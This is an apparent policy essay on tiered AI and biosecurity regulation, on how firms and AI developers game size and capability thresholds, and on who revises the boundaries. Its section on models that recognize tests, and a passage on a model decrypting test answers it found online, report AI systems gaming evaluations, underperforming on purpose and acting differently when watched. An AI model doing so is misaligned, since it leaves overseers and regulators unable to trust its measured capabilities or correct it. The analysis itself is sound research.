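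A guaranteed deadline would help, but the proposal does not specify its length or what happens if a committee misses it. Opening the data by default could release something dangerous, but keeping it restricted could still let a slow committee hold up research, as NIH committees do. US secrecy rules open most old files by default but keep nuclear weapons data closed.

The proposal also calls for a neutral arbiter, because research oversight has often depended on NIH, which pays for the research, and on committees inside universities, which benefit from it. Its second step only partly achieves this, since the first reviewer could still work for the same university as the researcher. The Board's power to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments reduces this conflict of interest.

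The rules would apply to every scientist, including those at private companies. Under the proposal, NIH and similar agencies would issue a first version if Congress is slow. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss enforcing that version through the conditions of NIH grants. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would not reach companies that take no NIH money, where outsiders already know least about what data exists. Other countries would eventually need similar rules, although the podcast's summary suggests that the United States could start alone because most of the highest-tier data comes from there.

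### Would the scheme have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Restrictions on pathogen data could do serious harm in an outbreak. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers lift BDL restrictions on any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak.

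In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the scheme doubts that this exemption would work quickly enough. Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories worldwide were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such findings to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research could have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel that might not yet have met would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

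The exemption works well for March 2020, when the outbreak was clearly significant, but less well for January. The genome would probably have been BDL-1 data, available to anyone who registered, so the delay would mostly have affected functional data. But even a registration rule might have delayed the genome's release. Pannu recounts that the Chinese researcher who released it did not ask the government's permission, and a more cautious scientist might have waited for advice on what the rules allowed.

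Pannu's account also points to a gap in the exemption, which would cover data on the pathogen causing the current outbreak but not on its relatives. Vaccine designers knew which part of the virus to target because scientists had spent years studying a related virus, the one behind the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. If data on that earlier virus had been restricted, vaccine developers could still have used it in a secure environment, but they would have needed approval first, ideally before the new outbreak.

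One improvement would be to let a public health agency lift restrictions immediately and have the Board review the decision afterwards. But the Board could not undo a mistake. If a suspected outbreak turned out to be a false alarm, the data would already be public.

### Grading users as well as tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework by Carter and Butchello that grades biological AI tools instead of their training data. The framework has four risk levels. The lowest includes, for example, a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact. An example at the highest level is a model that was trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and whose predictions scientists have checked in new experiments.

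The framework's checks also depend on how people access the tool. Someone who downloads the full model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. When people use an application programming interface (API) instead, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor requests and refuse some. API users therefore face checks one level lower than people who download the model.

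| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (very low)** | Anyone | Anyone |
| **2 (low)** | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| **3 (medium)** | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| **4 (high)** | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

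A user might need a working email address and a link to a relevant institution to count as identifiable and legitimate. The developer might also hold a video call or inspect official identification to check a user's reason, then look for publications or other signs that the user is part of the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA manufacturers often apply to their riskiest orders, because a digital tool supplies no physical material.

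Using an institutional email address as a proxy for good intentions lets in a dangerous person who works at a university and excludes honest researchers who have no such employer. Several people told Carter and Butchello that tests of legitimacy tend to favor rich, established institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. One wanted a person, not only software, to judge doubtful cases. Another feared that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

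Because attackers are rare, nearly everyone a check turns away will be honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 honest researchers and one attacker apply to use a tool, and that the check refuses 5% of honest applicants and 90% of attackers. It would turn away 500 honest researchers for a 90% chance of stopping one attacker. That could be worthwhile if the attacker might start a pandemic, but not for a low-risk tool, which is a good reason to make checks stricter for riskier tools.

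Pannu thinks that even minor barriers would help, because the people most likely to seek a pandemic virus are small groups and lone individuals, and much of the data can now be downloaded anonymously. But encrypting a dataset and leaving it on a public website may offer little protection if the key is also accessible. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6, when it got stuck on a test question, found the encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them.

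### Whom companies and laboratories admit

Several organizations already vary access by user, but not always for safety reasons. Carter and Butchello report that Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, through an API. To download the weights, users must show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. This test probably protects Google's business more than the public, since it excludes a company's vaccine researchers and admits a malicious academic. EvolutionaryScale likewise offers ESM3 through an API and provides a smaller open version for academic research.

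Microsoft's scheme has a clearer security purpose. The company worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening. A small organization with similar material told Carter and Butchello that it was considering three criteria for access: a verified identity, a link to the life sciences, and a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. Users would also sign an agreement. The organization expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly money on lawyers.

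Anthropic's exemptions from its weapons classifiers use a different kind of tier. Vetted users get the same model as everyone else, but with fewer blocked answers. Because the company keeps the weights, it can withdraw an exemption later, whereas a developer that has released a model's weights must rely on users to follow the license.

Academic developers have less reason to accept these burdens. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the University of Virginia academic, who serves on promotion committees, observes that such committees reward openly released code and models and mostly would not count a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. Hosting a tool also costs money for as long as anyone uses it. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This would cover much of the hosting cost but would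 not change how universities decide whom to promote.

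## How are AI tier boundaries gamed?

Gaming a tier boundary means changing a model's test results without changing the hazard. If a developer leaves virus data out of a biology model's training to keep it below a capability threshold, the model is less dangerous and the rule has worked. A developer who only trains the model to refuse the testers' questions has gamed the test if the model still answers those questions when they are reworded.

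A change that keeps a product below a regulatory threshold can reduce one hazard and leave another unchanged. In 2019, the Chinese company DJI launched its Mavic Mini drone at 249 grams, just below the 250 grams at which American owners had to register their drones. In Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version. A lighter drone does less damage if it falls on someone, but the Mavic Mini could still film over a prison wall.

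### How researchers spot gaming

France puts extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. If firms ignored this cutoff, their number would fall smoothly as size increased, roughly following a power law:

log(number of firms with *n* employees) = *a* − *β* log *n*

Researchers estimate *a* and *β*, then compare the curve with the actual count. If there are more firms than the curve predicts just below 50 employees and fewer just above, this suggests that firms are avoiding the cutoff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found this pattern in French tax data, with the excess starting at about 46 employees. The whole curve also shifted down for larger firms. A fixed cost of crossing the cutoff would not explain that shift, so they inferred a cost that grows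 with each worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

This method shows that firms react to a cutoff, but it cannot distinguish a firm that stopped hiring from one that misreported its headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked the tax returns against payroll records, which list every employee, and found no spike at 49 in the payroll data. Many firms of all sizes under-reported their headcount to the tax office, but the share doing so jumped from about 50% to 70% at the cutoff. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

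Employers risked little by misreporting headcount on their tax returns, which carried no tax penalty, whereas errors in payroll records could bring heavy fines. The declared headcount also affected whether firms had a works council. The share that had one rose from about 25% to 60% once declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when actual headcount passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues get similar results from payroll data because their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower curve among larger firms. The total cost of the French rules is therefore still open to dispute, but the payroll comparison is convincing evidence that many firms declaring 49 employees had more.

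### Banks and cars

Banks react to cutoffs by changing their actual size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter duties, including annual stress tests, on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and still stricter duties on those with more than $50 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below these cutoffs made fewer new loans and grew more slowly. Staying smaller is mostly not gaming, since a smaller bank does less damage if it fails, but it may also leave sound businesses without loans.

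Researchers can also estimate how much the rules cost banks from the number that gather just below a cutoff. In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) estimated that the rules cost a $50 billion bank about $4.16 million a year, or 0.52% of its profits. That is about the cost of 52 more compliance officers, and much less than most estimates banks gave in surveys, so AI companies' own estimates of what a higher tier would cost them also deserve caution.

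Some financial companies do avoid the $10 billion cutoff without reducing the activity it covers. A separate part of Dodd-Frank limits the debit card fees that banks above this size can charge shops. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a free-market think tank, financial technology companies therefore work through partner banks that stay below the cutoff. Customers make the same payments, but the shops pay higher fees. An AI developer could similarly spread its work across several small companies, unless the law counts them together.

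European carmakers gamed the measurement itself. The EU rated cars' carbon emissions in a laboratory and set limits based on the ratings. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road, which averaged more than 50% by the 2014 models. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* reports that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false.

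Reynaert and Sallee calculate that buyers still usually benefited overall, because gaming was cheaper than better engineering and firms passed on part of the saving in lower prices. The extra carbon harmed everyone else. Customers of an AI company that gamed a safety test might also get a cheaper and less restricted product, so regulators should not rely on them to complain.

### Chips designed around export limits

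The closest AI-related case is the United States' October 2022 restriction on chip exports to China. It applied only to chips that reached both a computing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The computing score is the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia could therefore escape the rule by reducing only a chip's score or only its speed.

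| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| **A800** | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| **H800** | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| **H20** | 2,368 | 900 | Designed to fall below the 2023 limits |

This was deliberate and legal, and Nvidia publicly described the A800 as meeting the government's test. The slower links were a handicap for training across thousands of chips, but engineers could work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

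In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped link speed from the test and restricted any data-center chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting the same power by combining many smaller chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day".

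New limits closed the first gap, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below them. Its score was just under the new cutoff of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was under the other cutoff of 3.2. This time the reduction was mostly real for training, since the H20's computing score is about 15% of the H800's. But its fast memory makes it good at running already-trained models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 too, though a few months later it agreed to grant some.

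### Why training compute is getting easier to avoid

AI laws mostly use training compute as their first filter. Three developments weaken it, although developers would have pursued all three without any law.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's output. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model. One with only 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a US mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The small model had acquired part of an ability that took far more compute to develop.

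How much of that compute the law sees depends on what it counts. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion parameters that took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. It uses this model to write 2 trillion tokens of text, and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing text takes about

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

| What the regulator counts | Total for the small model |
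|---|---|
| **Training the small model** | About 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| **Also writing the text** | About 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| **Also training the large model** | About 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

Only the last method puts the small model above the EU's cutoff for systemic risk and the states' cutoffs for frontier models. It would also put weak models above them, because a weak model trained on a little of the same text would get the same total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates it.

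Developers distill models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and there is no well-documented case of a company doing it to stay below a legal cutoff. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' output without permission. If so, DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of service, which is different from avoiding a legal cutoff.

The second development is giving a model more computing power when it is used. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation on them, with no change in its training compute. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because OpenAI had found better returns in later stages of training. These choices have obvious commercial explanations and are not evidence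 of avoidance, but they give a company near a training-compute cutoff a convenient alternative to a longer training run.

The third problem is disagreement over what belongs in the total. A developer has to decide how to treat failed runs, experiments and discarded synthetic data. California closed one gap by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The European Commission's guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the cutoff.

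Researchers could not easily use the French method to find out whether developers understate their figures. Epoch AI had counted only about 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and many of its totals are estimates because companies keep the actual figures secret. With so few models, several could easily fall just below the cutoff by chance.

### Choosing the class and the tests

A developer that classifies its own model has a reason to choose too low a tier, because a higher one would cost it more. A company that decides whether its own product qualifies for the EU's exemption from high-risk duties has the same incentive.

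Developers can also game capability thresholds, because they often choose the tests, the number of attempts and the results to publish. Suppose a model's true ability is 52 on some scale, the threshold is 50, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test will put the model below the threshold 34% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.66<sup>5</sup>, or about 87%, even though no score has been falsified.

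Developers have already chosen among results when they wanted high scores. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. This is good evidence that companies will be selective when a ranking matters to them, but only indirect evidence about safety tests, where Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes chosen the higher tier in doubtful cases.

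### Models that recognize a test

A secret document stays the same when someone checks it, but engineers can design a product to behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. AI models can also recognize tests and sometimes behave differently during them, even when no engineer intended it.

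In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published figures on how often models consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in the Institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

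A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affects behavior by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. In an automated audit, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from Anthropic's own report, which cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for barely estimating how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

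Models can look less safe in tests than in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results and telling it a false purpose worsened them. A model that guesses wrongly what the testers want may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

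That study concerned how safely models behave, but capability tiers depend on what models can do. The main worry with tiers is that a model will deliberately do badly on a test. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that some models underperformed on arithmetic when a high score would have stopped their release. The setting was artificial and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in real capability tests, but it does show that a model can score low deliberately.

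Even specialists can disagree about what a good test result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the Institute's tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

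| Problem | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Products designed just below a cutoff** | Several proxies at once, and a power to cover near misses | Designers can aim below all the proxies |
| **Work split between companies or hidden by distillation** | Anti-avoidance rules that count related work together | Hard to trace across companies |
| **Selective testing** | Outside testers who choose the tests | They need access that developers may refuse |
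| **False or flattering figures** | Random audits and penalties | Small fines may be worth risking |
| **Models that recognize tests** | Comparison with behavior in real use | Some evidence arrives only after release |

Several proxies work best when reaching any one of them is enough to trigger the rule. The 2022 US chip export rule covered only chips that reached both a performance threshold and an interconnect bandwidth threshold, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying under either one. The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute cutoff helps for the same reason, since a developer that stays at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cannot be sure of avoiding designation. However, this power also leaves honest developers less certain about whether their models will be designated.

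Anti-avoidance rules apply to the substance of a transaction rather than its form. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, the bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The states' revenue test takes a similar approach to company structure by including affiliates. In Europe, a provider that wrongly declares its system exempt to avoid the high-risk duties can be fined for the misclassification itself.

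The French case suggests checking developers' figures against records that someone else keeps or that are hard to falsify. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the government use payroll data to enforce the size rules. For training compute, the nearest equivalent would be cloud companies' bills and records of chip purchases. These would reveal a false total much more reliably than another form filled in by the developer, though a company that owns its data centers would have to be inspected.

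Audits do not have to cover everyone if the penalty is large enough. A company that cares only about money gains by cheating when

annual saving > chance of getting caught × penalty

If staying in a lower tier saves $5 million a year and regulators catch one cheat in 20, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter cheating. California's frontier law allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. Companies also fear bad publicity and lawsuits, so the deterrent is somewhat stronger than the fines alone.

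Outside testers reduce the selection problem, particularly if they commit to their tests and number of attempts before seeing results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent testing of leading systems both before and after release. But a model can recognize an outsider's test as easily as its developer's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who actively look for bad behavior. Internal use can provide some of this evidence before public release. It is most useful for common behavior, because ordinary work rarely reveals whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

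## Who revises AI tier boundaries, and how fast?

The US Commerce Department took a year to close the gap Nvidia found in its 2022 chip rule. Regulators need a faster way to move boundaries if they are to keep up with workarounds or better models. But whoever can tighten a boundary quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly, and the people affected may have no chance to object.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can object |
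|---|---|---|---|
| **EU legislation** | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the AI part of the Digital Omnibus | Either institution can block it |
| **The Commission's power over the compute cutoff** | The Commission | Drafting time, then up to three months for objections, or six if extended | Parliament or the Council can veto it |
| **California's yearly review** | A state department advises, and the legislature decides | Probably a year or more | Legislators, the governor and anyone who lobbies them |
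| **US executive action** | The president and agency heads | Days to months | Affected companies, with few legal rights |
| **Company frameworks** | Executives, usually with the board | As little as days | Nobody outside the company can block it |

### Legislation and delegated powers

Legislation is slow but gives the most people a say. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved much faster because some of the Act's duties were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and lawmakers separated it from the data protection changes because of that deadline, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March. The law followed in July, weeks before the deadline.

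The law delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the power to start them earlier if it decided that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around but which won't become earlier if the standards are ready early.

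The Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The later start therefore also extends this exemption to systems that go on sale during the delay.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this work by letting officials change a numerical cutoff. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP cutoff when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission must first consult national experts, and either Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting. The Commission may raise or lower the cutoff but has not yet changed it.

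Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to change them. Most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so a change recommended in December 2026 would probably not apply before January 2028.

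### How companies have revised their frameworks

AI companies can rewrite their own thresholds without outside approval. Since the start of 2025, some changes have made a threshold stricter or clearer, while others have kept the threshold but weakened the response to a model crossing it.

| Revision | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, March 2025** | Split its threshold for automated AI research in two, and added one for helping state weapons programs | Clarified and extended |
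| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosened a safeguard |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready | Loosened the consequences |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Replaced four risk levels with two, and stopped tracking persuasion | Clarified thresholds but narrowed coverage |
| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened |
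| **Google DeepMind, April 2026** | Added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe | Tightened |

Comparing only the capability thresholds would miss the two changes that loosened Anthropic's policy most. The change on insiders is the more awkward of the two because it came eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 and had to meet the standard. Anthropic may have realized that it could not stop a skilled employee with broad access, but outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a decision to weaken the standard just before having to meet it.

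Anthropic defended dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones may set the pace. The argument is serious, and the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, though no promise required it to. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause.

SB 53 now adds a modest check by requiring a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may still loosen the framework before explaining why.

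### The unpublished federal boundary

The fastest changes of 2026 came from the US government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, says President Trump's June executive order on AI security was prompted by Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

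The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer a model for testing and, if it qualifies, give the government early access. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

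Agencies had until 1 August to set this up. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order and before the new boundary existed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the whole public lost access. Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so Anthropic had few formal ways to object.

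Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a general launch in early July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The law journal Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. That may be right, but courts have nothing to block when a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did.

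The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is merely unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. The group Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as a very partial disclosure. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

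Most of what the public knows about the White House framework's coverage comes from leaks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework who say it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. Officials discussed the details with technology companies at a White House meeting on 4 August.

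Apart from sparing developers some uncertainty, the exemption for open American models matters only for a model capable enough to cross the threshold. One argument for the exemption is that these models trail the best closed ones, so reviewing them would burden their developers for little benefit, but a model that trails far enough would fall below the threshold anyway. Mistakes are hardest to fix with an open model above the threshold because its developer, unlike the developer of a closed model, cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded copies.

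### What secrecy costs, and what it protects

A developer that cannot read the boundary has to guess whether its next model will cross it. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about what counts as "state-of-the-art". According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could plan from the draft, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The exemption probably reduces that disadvantage for American open-weight developers, but it doesn't help a small company with a closed model.

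Secrecy also makes mistakes and favoritism harder to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly choose one political party as a "trusted partner" and not the other. That example is hypothetical, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without published criteria. In August, even a group of Democratic senators had to write to the White House to ask how it assesses models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

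The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A published hacking test could show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA thinks AI can exploit. Developers could train their models on the questions, or a model could come across the answers in its training data. If the passing score were public, a developer could aim just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips.

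These reasons justify hiding the questions, and perhaps the score. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who decides, which models are exempt, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result. The government's own secrecy system makes the same distinction by restricting access to Top Secret documents but publishing the executive order that defines Top Secret.

Outsiders can check standards that aren't published. The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting federally funded research centers with security clearances assess the standards, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers take no money from the AI developers they would assess, but they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

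### Three bills with different ways to set standards

Three proposals in Congress would give these decisions to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main standard** | No binding federal safety standards; companies follow their own frameworks | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
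| **Who tests** | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Power to stop a model** | Emergency orders | Refusal of a license | Blocked release, and emergency orders |

FRONTIER gives the most detail on moving a boundary. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it took only seven weeks to get from discussion draft to introduced bill. The July version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts with the same 10<sup>26</sup> compute cutoff as the state laws. It then adds two higher tiers based on money received and spent over the previous 36 months:

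- A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

The state laws put a start-up that has raised billions in the lower tier if it has little revenue. Counting spending partly closes this gap, but a laboratory with almost no revenue would still fall outside the upper tier.

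The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the cutoffs at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any change would go through public comment and take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The Under Secretary could only raise the cutoffs, so covering smaller models would take a new act of Congress. The rules on what company frameworks must contain would be reviewed every year, with no such restriction on changes.

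SAFE would give officials more power over the pace of AI development. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A regulator that was falling behind could then slow capability growth as well as speed up its rulemaking. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

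### What 18 months of progress means for a cutoff

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend holds, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>

| Wait | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
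|---|---|---|---|
| **Objection period for the EU compute cutoff** | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| **FRONTIER's minimum delay after a final rule** | About 6 | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| **EU delay for Annex III systems** | 16 | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| **SAFE's wait for most measures** | 18 | 5 | 32-fold |
| **FRONTIER's longest gap between reviews** | 24 | 6.7 | About 100-fold |

The longest horizon METR measured on its newer, harder tasks was about 27 hours. A 32-fold rise would bring it to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The projection depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the slower trend METR had found in early 2025, it would rise only sixfold in the same 18 months.

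Even a 32-fold rise would not make models 32 times as dangerous, because harm doesn't rise smoothly with task length. A small improvement may make a model far more dangerous if the model previously failed at the last step of an attack. If it could already complete every step, being able to work for another month may add only a little danger. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so a longer horizon is better evidence of hacking ability than of the ability to grow a virus in a laboratory.

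The rise also doesn't mean that a cutoff based directly on a hazard has to move. The ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, will be about as dangerous in 18 months as it is now, unless defenses improve. But more models will have it. Regulators would need more testers and harder tests, and models that companies released during the wait could cross the cutoff before the new duties applied.

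A compute cutoff is different because it is a proxy for ability, and the link between the two keeps changing. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. Over 18 months the gain is 3<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 5.2, so a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would then take about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator would have to lower the cutoff about fivefold to keep covering the same ability, but would raise it as companies build larger models if the aim were to cover only the most advanced ones.

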